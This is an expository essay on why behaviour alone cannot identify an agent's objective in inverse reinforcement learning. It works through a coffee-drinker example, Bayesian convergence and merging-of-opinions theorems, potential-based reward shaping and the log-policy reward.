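# Why more data does not remove the influence of the prior when objectives cannot be identified from behaviour

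## Background: inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the inverse problem to machine learning in 2000, although econometricians had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures and shows that their central models lead to the same choice probabilities.

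Inferring objectives from behaviour has mostly mundane applications. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions economists who watch workers choose between job offers and engineers who record expert helicopter pilots. In the largest published case that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model to 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%.

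Inferring someone's objective is useful for predicting what they will do when conditions change. If conditions stay the same, copying their past behaviour is enough. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars very heavily for a long time, so its records contain little evidence of what buyers do under a low tax. Economists estimated what Danish buyers want from a car and used that to calculate how they would respond to taxes nobody had tried. Such a calculation is only as reliable as the inferred objective. Rawat and Rust warn that an estimated reward can fit the observed behaviour perfectly but still differ from the true reward and give wrong predictions about a new situation.

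### Policies, reward functions and planners

A policy specifies what an agent does in each situation, or the probability that it takes each action. A reward function describes what the agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. "Objective" and "values" are looser words for what those numbers represent.

Inferring what someone wants from what they do requires an assumption about how their wants lead to their actions. Most inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods assume that people act optimally for their reward function, apart from random noise in some cases. But people also make systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An observer who allows only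 for noise is liable to interpret a mistake that someone makes every day as a preference.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat the connection as a second unknown, the planner, which maps a reward function to a policy and contains all the agent's rationality, habits and biases. A planner $p$ applied to a reward function $R$ gives a policy $\pi = p(R)$. Any pair $(p, R)$ that yields the policy is a decomposition of it.

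An observer who sees only behaviour can learn at most the policy $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so watching longer would add nothing. The observer must still recover two unknowns, the planner and the reward function, from the policy they jointly produce, which is a bit like recovering two numbers from their product. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in one line that, without some restriction on the planner, every reward function fits every policy.

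### A person who usually drinks coffee

Take a person who has coffee on 80% of mornings and tea on the other 20%. Every morning presents the same situation, and today's drink has no effect on tomorrow's, so the whole policy comes down to one number, the probability of coffee. Suppose that number depends on three others:

$$P(\text{coffee}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\beta\Delta+\eta))}$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much more the person wants coffee than tea, and it is negative if they prefer tea. With only two drinks on offer, it is the only part of the reward function that matters. $\beta$ measures how closely the person's choices follow their preference. At $\beta = 0$, preference has no effect on choice. Habit aside, a person with a large positive $\beta$ almost always takes the drink they prefer, while with a negative $\beta$ they tend to take the other one. $\eta$ is habit, a pull towards coffee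 that doesn't depend on what the person wants. Together, $\beta$ and $\eta$ make up the planner.

When $\eta$ is zero and $\beta$ is positive, the formula above is the standard choice rule, called softmax in machine learning and logit in economics. It makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its value. If coffee has value $v_c$ and tea $v_t$, the probability of coffee is $e^{\beta v_c}/(e^{\beta v_c}+e^{\beta v_t})$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{\beta v_c}$ gives the formula with $\Delta = v_c - v_t$. Habit and a negative $\beta$ are added to allow for a planner that does something other than pursue the reward with some noise.

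The formula is easiest to use backwards. Solving for the exponent gives $\beta\Delta+\eta = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, so coffee on 80% of mornings, which is odds of 4 to 1, requires $\beta\Delta+\eta = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$. There are many ways to reach that total. Three of the following four hypotheses do:

| Hypothesis | The person | $\Delta$ | $\beta$ | $\eta$ | $\beta\Delta+\eta$ | P(coffee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
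| C | wants coffee | 1.386 | 1 | 0 | 1.386 | 80% |
| H | is indifferent and acts from habit | 0 | any | 1.386 | 1.386 | 80% |
| T | wants tea and systematically errs | −1.386 | −1 | 0 | 1.386 | 80% |
| W | weakly wants coffee | 0.405 | 1 | 0 | 0.405 | 60% |

The formula does not rule out T, although most people will find it far-fetched, and perhaps it is. The differences between C, H and T matter to anyone who wants to do this person a favour. A year's supply of coffee is a good present under C, no better or worse than tea under H, and the wrong choice under T.

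Doubling $\Delta$ and halving $\beta$ leaves the policy unchanged, so the size of $\Delta$ has no meaning on its own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, lists this ambiguity between reward scale and noise scale among the familiar reasons why rewards are not unique. Setting $\beta$ to 1 or −1, as in the table, is a convention that gives $\Delta$ a unit.

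Even under C, the tea mornings have more than one reading. In the economists' version, the person chooses tea on those days because of small things that they know about and the observer does not, such as a sore throat. In the machine-learning version, the person places some value on randomising. Kang proves that the two versions give exactly the same distribution over the observable record once their scales match. In a third reading, which Rawat and Rust find in an early Bayesian form of IRL, the departures from the best option are errors.

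### Bayes's rule in odds form

An observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis, the prior, and after seeing some data $D$ holds a revised one, the posterior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. For any two hypotheses $A$ and $B$, Bayes's rule relates these as follows:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

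The data enter only through the last factor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* emphasizes. When observations are independent, as the mornings are here, the likelihood ratio for the whole record is the product of the ratios for the individual observations.

Each coffee morning multiplies the odds of C over W by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, and each tea morning multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. Ten mornings with eight coffees and two teas therefore multiply the odds by $1.33^8 \times 0.5^2 \approx 2.5$. An observer who began by thinking W twice as likely as C would now lean slightly towards C.

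Observing more breakfasts does not change the odds of C against T, because a coffee morning multiplies them by 0.8/0.8 and a tea morning by 0.2/0.2, and both ratios are 1. If one observer starts at 20 to 1 in favour of C and another starts at even odds, each will still have their starting odds after thirty years of breakfasts.

### Identifiable quantities and equivalent hypotheses

In econometrics, two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they give every possible set of data the same probability. C, H and T are observationally equivalent with respect to records of what the person drinks, though some other kind of data might separate them. No estimator that uses only such records can distinguish observationally equivalent hypotheses, a result Kang states for reward functions.

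A quantity is identifiable if the probability distribution of the data fixes it, so that unlimited data would reveal it. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the two dozen or more senses that econometricians have given the word "identification", breaks the definition into two steps. The first is to establish what unlimited data of the available kind would reveal. The second is to ask whether this information, together with the model, determines the quantity uniquely.

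Observing unlimited breakfasts would reveal only P(coffee). This determines $\beta\Delta+\eta$, so that sum is identifiable, but $\Delta$ is not, because it is 1.386 under C, zero under H and −1.386 under T. In general, a function of the parameters is identifiable when it has the same value under all observationally equivalent hypotheses (Dufour and Hsiao, 2006). The identified set is the set of hypotheses that remain compatible with unlimited data. If the person's long-run rate of coffee is 80%, the identified set among the four hypotheses is C, H and T.

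The problem is much older than IRL. Lewbel traces the textbook version to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve mapped out by shifts in demand. More prices and quantities of the same kind would have made the estimate of the supply curve more precise, but would not have revealed the demand curve.

Lewbel also insists that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment, and the coffee drinker shows how much the model can matter. If we assume that $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0$, which is roughly what an IRL method does when it treats people as rational apart from noise, $\Delta$ becomes identifiable, with the value 1.386. The record of breakfasts is the same as before, so the assumption alone excludes H and T.

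### Simplicity as a source of prior odds

Where the likelihood ratio is 1, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, so the source of the prior matters a good deal. One candidate is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Simplicity is usually made exact as description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of length $K$ a weight of $2^{-K}$, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts at odds of 1 to 1,024 against that rival. For IRL the hypothesis is a decomposition, and the program has to describe the planner and the reward function together. These lengths depend on the language in which the program is written. For any two languages they differ by at most a constant, the length of a description of one language in the other, but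 Armstrong and Mindermann note that this constant can be arbitrarily large. One could even design a language in which a chosen decomposition has the code "0" and all the others have extremely long codes.

Two observers of the coffee drinker might start with different priors, one based on simplicity and the other on long experience of people at breakfast. Theorems on Bayesian convergence give conditions under which such observers come to agree as their shared data accumulates. These theorems seem to apply to the choice between C and W, but not to the choice between C and T. Explanations of real behaviour usually differ in several ways at once, including how strongly the person wants something, how much is habit, and what counts as a mistake. Which of these differences will data settle, and what settles the others?

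## Check what the convergence theorems promise

A prior washes out when its influence on the posterior disappears as data accumulates. Of the theorems that give conditions for this, some show that an observer's posterior converges on the true hypothesis, and others show that two observers' forecasts of future data converge. Both conclusions hold when the observers are estimating the bias of a coin, so it is easy to quote one theorem where the argument needs the other. When they are inferring what a person wants, their forecasts of the person's behaviour can converge even if their posteriors don't converge on the person's true objective.

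### How quickly data overcomes a prior

Washing out works well for the choice between C, on which the person has coffee on 80% of mornings, and W, on which the rate is 60%. It helps to measure evidence in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that one bit doubles the odds. A coffee morning is worth $\log_2(0.8/0.6) \approx 0.415$ bits in favour of C, and a tea morning is worth exactly one bit in favour of W. If the true rate is 80%, the average morning contributes

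$$0.8 \times 0.415 - 0.2 \times 1 \approx 0.132 \text{ bits}$$

against W. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is zero only when they are the same.

Suppose an observer starts out thinking W a million times as likely as C. Those odds amount to about 19.9 bits, so it takes about 151 mornings, or five months, to bring them to even. Another 75 or so make C a thousand times as likely as W. Luck can move the break-even point by fifty mornings in either direction. Even extreme priors take surprisingly little data to overcome, because the number of mornings needed grows with the logarithm of the odds. An observer who started at a billion to one would need only about 75 more mornings than one who started at a million to one.

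Similar hypotheses take much longer to separate. If W's rate were 79% instead of 60%, each morning would provide about 0.00044 bits of evidence, and overcoming the same million-to-one prior would take some 45,000 mornings, or 124 years. Pooling the records of a thousand people known to be alike would cut that to about 45 days. Pooling cannot separate C from T, the hypothesis that the person wants tea and systematically errs, because each morning provides zero bits for every person in the pool.

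The calculation assumes that the true rate is one of those under consideration. If it isn't, the posterior still converges on the hypotheses closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. An observer who considers only C, T and W will abandon W whenever the true rate is above about 71%, even if it is 75% and all three are wrong. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that the posterior has settled on the true rate.

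### Concentration on the true hypothesis

Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the convergence theorem generalises this arithmetic. It assumes a finite list of hypotheses, each with a positive prior probability, and independent observations whose distribution is different under each hypothesis. If one of the hypotheses is true, then with probability 1 its posterior probability tends to 1. This is because the log odds of the true hypothesis against any other are a sum of terms with a positive average, so they grow without limit by the law of large numbers. The Likelihood Ratio Convergence Theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar result, that the posterior probabilities of false hypotheses very probably approach 0 as evidence accumulates.

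In 1949 Joseph Doob proved a result that allows a continuum of hypotheses, such as every possible bias of a coin. Each hypothesis corresponds to a value of a parameter $\theta$, and the result assumes that different values give different distributions of the data. Under some further technical conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the true $\theta$, except possibly when the true value lies in a set to which the prior gives probability zero. This concentration is called posterior consistency.

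Doob's proof uses the assumption that different parameters give different distributions of data only in its last step. For any set $A$ of parameter values, the observer's probability for $A$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its value now. (An observer who expected tomorrow's evidence to raise the probability on balance should have raised it already.) A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge, and this one converges to the probability of $A$ given the entire infinite record. The argument so far holds for any hypotheses, including C and T. The last step uses the assumption to conclude that the infinite record determines $\theta$, as the long-run frequency of heads determines a coin's bias, so the limit is 1 if the truth lies in $A$ and 0 if it doesn't.

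The exception for a set of prior probability zero is larger than it sounds, because the observer's own prior determines which sets have probability zero. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) gives the example of someone who starts out certain that a coin has a one-third chance of heads. This person's posterior is consistent if the chance is one-third and wrong otherwise. That is compatible with Doob's theorem, since the prior gives every other value probability zero. Belot objects that Bayesians have to be certain they will eventually succeed, even at tasks contrived so that failure is the typical outcome.

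### Agreement about future observations

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a convergence theorem that does not use parameters. It concerns two observers who see the same sequence of observations but hold different probability measures, $P$ and $Q$, over the whole infinite sequence. Suppose $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, meaning that every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$. Then, with $Q$-probability 1, the observers' forecasts of the entire future, given the past they have both seen, become arbitrarily close. This convergence is called merging of opinions. If $P$ is also absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, both observers assign it probability 1.

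"Close" here means a small total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two observers give to any single event. The distance runs from 0 to 1. The events include tomorrow's drink, but also ones that no finite number of observations can settle, such as whether the long-run rate of coffee exceeds 70%, so this is a very demanding standard.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, sets out a proof based on the likelihood ratio between the observers themselves:

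$$Z_n = \frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

Each new observation $x$ multiplies $Z_n$ by $Q(x \mid \text{past})/P(x \mid \text{past})$. Averaged with the weights $P(x \mid \text{past})$, those multipliers come to 1, so $Z_n$ is a martingale under $P$. It converges to a limit $Z_\infty$, and absolute continuity ensures that this limit is the likelihood ratio for the complete sequence. The ratio $Z_\infty/Z_n$ is then the likelihood ratio for everything still to come, which leads to a formula for the distance between the two forecasts:

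$$d_n = \frac{E_P\big[\,|Z_\infty - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_1,\dots,x_n\big]}{2Z_n}$$

The numerator tends to zero as $Z_n$ converges, and the denominator tends to a positive number with $Q$-probability 1, so $d_n$ tends to zero. Roughly speaking, once the likelihood ratio has stopped changing, the observers can't still disagree much about the future. Without absolute continuity, the ratio can instead tend to zero on sequences typical under $P$ and to infinity on those typical under $Q$.

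Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, found this kind of proof elegant but unintuitive and replaced it with one about bets. Suppose one observer is certain that the rate of coffee is 80% and another is certain that it is 60%. The second pays the first \$3 on every coffee morning and collects \$7 on every tea morning. The 80% observer expects to gain $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 7 = 1$ dollar a morning, and the 60% observer expects to gain $0.4 \times 7 - 0.6 \times 3 = 1$ dollar a morning. If they keep betting, the law of large numbers implies that each is certain of gaining a dollar a morning on average in the long run. They can't both gain, so each is certain of an outcome that the other considers impossible, and absolute continuity fails. Miller and Sanchirico show how to construct such bets from any disagreement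 that keeps recurring, so observers who satisfy absolute continuity cannot go on disagreeing about the data.

The bets also show how much the condition assumes. It requires the observers to agree in advance on every long-run average that either of them is sure of. Miller and Sanchirico doubt that this is realistic when the possible sequences are uncountable, as they are for an endless run of breakfasts. Nielsen and Stewart prove in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that observers who share their evidence can't be sure of merging without the condition. If absolute continuity holds only in part, an observer should expect either full agreement or the maximum distance of 1. For example, an observer who gives C a probability of 70% and W 30% should expect a 30% chance of ending up at distance 1 from someone who is certain of C.

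### A coin with a fixed bias

The QuantEcon lecture simulates two people, a sceptic and an optimist, watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The sceptic's prior for the coin's bias is Beta(1,8), with mean 0.11, and the optimist's is Beta(8,1), with mean 0.89. The total variation distance between their forecasts of future flips starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.23 after 600 flips. By then their probabilities for heads on the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, so most of the remaining disagreement is about the distant future. The distance falls roughly as $5.85/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of flips, so reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 flips.

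The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover this example. Both priors spread their probability smoothly over all biases, so both observers give probability zero to a long-run frequency of heads of exactly 0.65, which this coin produces with probability one. The theorem allows exceptions on sequences to which the observers give probability zero, and these include every sequence this coin is likely to produce. The theorem does cover a coin whose bias is drawn at random from one of the priors. QuantEcon ran 80 such simulations, drawing the bias from the sceptic's prior, and the average distance was 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. The slowest runs had biases below 0.004, where the optimist's prior has almost no weight.

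The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers a fixed bias. It applies to models with finitely many parameters and a smooth likelihood, when the data identify the parameters and the prior density is positive and continuous around the true value. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution whose centre and width do not depend on the prior. For the coin, the centre is the observed frequency of heads and the variance is $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the true bias, so the sceptic's and the optimist's posteriors approach the same distribution. The theorem also provides a rate of convergence, which neither Doob's theorem nor the merging theorem does.

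Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem also concerns a fixed truth, but it extends to models with infinitely many parameters. The posterior concentrates on the truth if two conditions hold. First, the prior must give positive probability to the hypotheses within any given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. Second, there must be statistical tests that distinguish the truth from all hypotheses outside any given neighbourhood of it, with error rates that shrink to zero as data accumulates. No such test exists for C against T, because any rule for rejecting T on the basis of breakfasts rejects it equally often whether T or C is true. Its two error rates therefore always add up to 1, as they would if the rule were a coin toss.

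In the coin example, both observers' probabilities for the next flip approach 0.65, but their forecasts of the whole future stay at distance 1 from those of someone who knows the bias, because neither observer ever gives positive probability to a bias of exactly 0.65. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, study a weaker form of merging that covers only the near future and does not require absolute continuity. Convergence results for universal priors, which cover all computable hypotheses, are also about predicting observations.

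### Agreement about breakfast without agreement about wants

QuantEcon also shows that, for the coin, the distance between the two forecasts of the whole future equals the distance between the two posteriors for the bias. A long enough future would reveal the bias, so people who agree about the future must also agree about the bias. This equality depends on different biases giving different data, and it does not hold for the coffee drinker.

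Suppose Ruth and Paul watch the same person's breakfasts. Ruth thinks C is twenty times as likely as T, Paul thinks they are equally likely, and the two also assign different probabilities to W. The table shows their probabilities before the first morning and after 100 mornings, 80 of them with coffee.

| | Ruth, before | Paul, before | Ruth, after | Paul, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: wants coffee | 60% | 10% | 95.2% | 50.0% |
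| T: wants tea and errs | 3% | 10% | 4.8% | 50.0% |
| W: weakly wants coffee | 37% | 80% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Coffee tomorrow | 72.6% | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The two observers' forecasts have merged almost completely. Their probability measures over breakfasts are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, because each is a mixture of an 80% process and a 60% process with positive weight on both, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. It also covers the true process, because both observers gave the 80% rate a positive probability from the start. They could not now make a bet with each other on future breakfasts that both would expect to win by more than a trivial amount.

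Ruth and Paul now disagree more about whether the person wants tea. Ruth's probability has risen from 3% to 4.8% and Paul's from 10% to 50%, so the gap between them has grown from 7 percentage points to 45. Paul had been fairly confident that the person wants coffee, but most of that confidence came from W. The data eliminated W and redistributed its probability to C and T in the ratio they had in Paul's prior.

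Shared evidence can widen disagreement in ordinary cases too. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who give an event probabilities of 10% and 90% and are about to see an unrelated fair coin toss. Both give a probability of 50% to the proposition that the event and heads either both occur or both fail to occur. When the coin lands heads, their probabilities for it become 10% and 90%. Finding out whether the event occurred would bring them back into agreement, but no number of breakfasts would do so for Ruth and Paul.

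Savage's and Doob's theorems require distinct parameters to give distinct distributions of the data, and this condition fails here because C and T are distinct but give the same distribution. Absolute continuity still holds, even if we extend Ruth's and Paul's measures to cover wants as well as breakfasts, because each measure gives all three hypotheses a positive probability. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not require distinct distributions, but only because its conclusion is restricted to events in the sequence the observers are watching, and wanting tea is not one of them.

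*Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) gives the most explicit version of the condition. It assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. A "world" fixes which sentences are true, and an observer learns, one at a time, whether each sentence on a list is true or false. The list is separating if any two different worlds disagree about at least one sentence on it. When the list is separating, then in almost every world the probability of each true sentence in the language tends to 1 and that of each false sentence tends to 0. Two observers who consider the same things impossible also come to agree across all sentences at once. Gaifman and Snir add that, without further assumptions, nobody can estimate how long this takes.

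Once the language includes "this person wants tea", two worlds can have the same breakfasts every morning for ever but differ in whether the person wants tea or coffee. No sentence about breakfasts is true in one and false in the other, so a list of breakfasts is not separating and the theorem no longer applies. Removing the sentence about wants restores the theorem, but its conclusion is then only about breakfasts.

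Nielsen and Stewart impose the same requirement, which they call complete evidence: the evidence must eventually settle every event of interest. They point out that when evidence is complete, an observer can't coherently expect the distance between two posteriors to converge to 0.6, or to any other value between 0 and 1. For Ruth and Paul, the distance converges to about 0.45 once we include opinions about wants, and their prior odds between C and T determine that number. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz have shown that lasting disagreement can also arise from slight uncertainty about how to interpret the data.

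The merged forecasts are enough to predict more breakfasts of the same kind, but they don't help in choosing a present for this person.

### Failures that a different prior would cure

Critics of Bayesian convergence often cite counterexamples by David Freedman and by Persi Diaconis and Freedman. In these counterexamples the parameter is identifiable, so unlimited data would determine it, but the prior keeps the posterior from converging to the true value.

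Belot summarises Freedman's 1963 results for independent repetitions of a chance process. If the process has finitely many possible outcomes, a prior is consistent at a hypothesis exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that hypothesis. For example, a prior that does this for every rate at which someone might drink coffee will converge on the true rate. If there are infinitely many possible outcomes, then for any two hypotheses, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first but becomes more and more concentrated on the second when the first is true. In a topological sense of "typical", a typical prior for such a process gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis and is still inconsistent at typical hypotheses.

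Diaconis and Freedman found in 1986 that the posterior can be inconsistent in a problem statisticians might actually face. They considered estimating the location of a quantity from measurements whose error distribution is unknown, with a popular prior, the Dirichlet process, on that distribution. QuantEcon reports that the posterior can be inconsistent even at values within the prior's support.

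The remedy in these cases is a better prior. Some priors for Freedman's problem are consistent at every hypothesis, and statisticians know sufficient conditions for consistency in other models with infinitely many parameters. Those conditions often include identifiability. No prior is consistent at both C and T, because the two hypotheses generate the same records with the same probabilities. If the posterior concentrates on C given such records, it cannot also concentrate on T. A prior that rules out T will be right if C is true, but it rules out T before any breakfast is recorded.

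Belot's own example is a coin with a two-thirds bias towards either heads or tails, which may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the direction of the bias but not the denomination. Belot points out that Bayesians are not overconfident about this kind of problem. An observer with one of Freedman's bad priors is certain of reaching the truth and gets no warning. But Paul only has to compare the probabilities that C and T give to the data to work out, before the first breakfast, that he will never get past even odds between them.

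## Find the objectives that behaviour cannot tell apart

Paul's comparison of C with T works for any set of hypotheses. Two hypotheses belong in the same group if every possible record is as probable under one as under the other. Data can change the odds between groups, but not the odds between hypotheses in the same group. Of the four coffee hypotheses, C, H and T form one group and W forms another.

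*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls such a grouping an invariance partition. It also groups hypotheses by the answer each implies to the observer's question. If hypotheses that imply the same data always imply the same answer, the ambiguity is harmless for that purpose. The differences between C, H and T don't matter to a forecaster, because all three give coffee a probability of 80% tomorrow, but they do matter to someone choosing a present.

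Nobody can list every reward function, so in practice one looks for changes to a reward function that leave the distribution of the data unchanged. In an easy case, the observer watches one agent in one environment, meaning a fixed set of situations and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The observer also knows the planner, which is softmax with a known amount of noise.

### Constants and scale

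Adding 5 to the value of both coffee and tea does not change the probability of choosing either, because softmax depends only on the difference between their values. Similarly, adding 5 to the reward at every step of a long sequence of choices does not change behaviour if the agent cannot control how long the sequence lasts. If the agent could stop at any time and receive zero from then on, the extra 5 per step would make it continue for longer.

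Whether the scale of the reward matters depends on the planner. Someone who always takes the best option behaves the same way if every reward doubles. But if they choose by softmax with a known noise level, doubling $\Delta$, the strength of the preference for coffee, would raise the rate at which they choose coffee from 80% to 94%. If the noise level is unknown, the scale is arbitrary, as it was in the coffee formula.

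Armstrong and Mindermann regard both ambiguities as unproblematic because neither changes which outcomes the agent prefers. That seems right for a single agent, but an observer who wanted to add up several people's rewards would still need a way to compare their units.

### Shaping

In the original example, today's drink has no effect on tomorrow. Suppose instead that the person wakes with a clear head if they drank coffee the day before, and with a headache from caffeine withdrawal if they drank herbal tea.

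Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s'|s,a)$ the probability that the next state is $s'$. Let $\beta$ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives the weight of tomorrow's reward relative to today's. (This is not the $\beta$ of the coffee formula, which measured how closely choices follow preferences and which stays at 1 here, with no habit.) Now pick any function $h$ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward:

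$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

This change, known as potential-based reward shaping, leaves behaviour unchanged for every $h$. Roughly speaking, the agent gains $\beta h(s')$ in reward for moving to state $s'$ and loses $h(s')$ one step later. Discounted back to the time of the move, that loss is $\beta h(s')$, so the two cancel. Only $-h$ of the starting state remains, which the agent can't affect.

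Kang gives a short proof. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the long-run value of an action and $V(s)$ for the long-run value of being in a state. For a softmax chooser these satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

and the probability of each action is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. Try $Q(s,a) - h(s)$ as the long-run value of an action under $r_h$. Lowering every $Q$ in a state by $h(s)$ lowers $V(s)$ by $h(s)$ too. Substituting this into the first equation, the terms in $h(s')$ cancel and the equation holds. Because $\beta$ is below 1, the equations have only one bounded solution, so this must be it. All actions in a given state have lost the same amount, and softmax depends only on differences, so the policy is unchanged.

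In the headache example, take $\beta = 0.9$ and let $r$ be the reward of someone who prefers coffee to tea by 1.39 and doesn't mind headaches. Set $h$ to −3.08 for a clear head and 0 for a headache. The two rewards are then as follows.

| On waking | Drink | $r$ | $r_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear head | coffee | 1.39 | 1.69 |
| clear head | tea | 0 | 3.08 |
| headache | coffee | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| headache | tea | 0 | 0 |

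Under $r_h$ the person likes tea better than coffee by 1.39, but values a clear head at 3.08 a morning. Choosing coffee gives them 1.39 less today and a clear head tomorrow, which is worth 0.9 × 3.08 = 2.77 today. Overall, coffee is better by 1.39, the same margin as under $r$. Both people drink coffee on 80% of mornings, whether or not they woke up with a headache, so no record of their breakfasts will distinguish them.

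Suppose a doctor prescribes a pill that prevents the headaches. Both drinks now lead to a clear head, so only the taste matters. The person with reward $r$ still has coffee on 80% of mornings, while the person with reward $r_h$ drops to 20% because tea is now their better option. Both people are rational, but they had different reasons for the same habit.

Some questions about value can be answered before the pill arrives. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) proves that behaviour identifies the difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change. For someone who starts with a clear head, always drinking coffee is worth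 13.9 more than always drinking tea under $r$. Under $r_h$ the two policies are worth 16.9 and 3.1, and the difference is again 13.9. We could therefore work out how much value this person would lose if coffee were banned, in the units set by the noise level, without learning why they drink it.

### The log-policy reward

The equations for $Q$ and $V$ also show that shaping is the only ambiguity left in this setting. Softmax implies that $\ln \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Replacing $Q$ by its definition and rearranging gives

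$$r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \beta\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Unlimited data reveal $\pi$ and $p$, but not $V$. If two rewards produce the same policy, subtracting one from the other cancels the logarithms and leaves a shaping term.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any function $V$, exactly one reward function has $V$ as its long-run values and produces the observed policy. They also explain the result by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain undetermined. In the headache example, there are four rewards and two observed rates, so two numbers are free, one for each waking state. The original coffee drinker has a single state, so one number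 is free, and changing it only adds a constant to every reward.

Choosing $V = 0$ everywhere gives the simplest member of the family, $r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a|s)$. For the coffee drinker this is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for coffee and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for tea. This log-policy reward restates what the agent does as a reward. It exists for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and it always fits perfectly. Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator.

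An observer who adopts the log-policy reward will predict the same behaviour in every new environment with the same states and actions, because the solution $V = 0$ holds whatever the transition probabilities are. Copying the old policy would give the same predictions, and the purpose of inferring an objective was to improve on them. In the headache example, $r$ is the log-policy reward plus 1.61. An observer who used $r$ for a person whose real reward was $r_h$ would predict coffee on 80% of mornings after the pill, when the true figure is 20%.

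Even a careful observer could make this kind of assumption. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, makes a comparable one when it treats the probability of an action as proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future.

### From econometrics to recent work on IRL

Cao and colleagues trace the general question to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether watching an optimal controller would reveal the costs it was minimising. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994 with showing that behaviour does not identify the objective in dynamic discrete choice. Andrew Ng and colleagues described shaping in machine learning in 1999. According to Kang, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in discrete choice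 models. Cao and colleagues then gave the corresponding result for IRL.

Skalse and colleagues extended the analysis to other planners and other kinds of data. They showed that an agent who always takes the best action reveals less about its reward than one who chooses by softmax. If someone has coffee on 80% of mornings, an observer who knows the noise level can work out the size of the preference, but someone who has coffee every morning could have any positive preference for it. Even a constant reward fits, as Cao and colleagues note, because it makes every action optimal. An optimal agent also avoids some states, so the observer learns very little about the rewards there.

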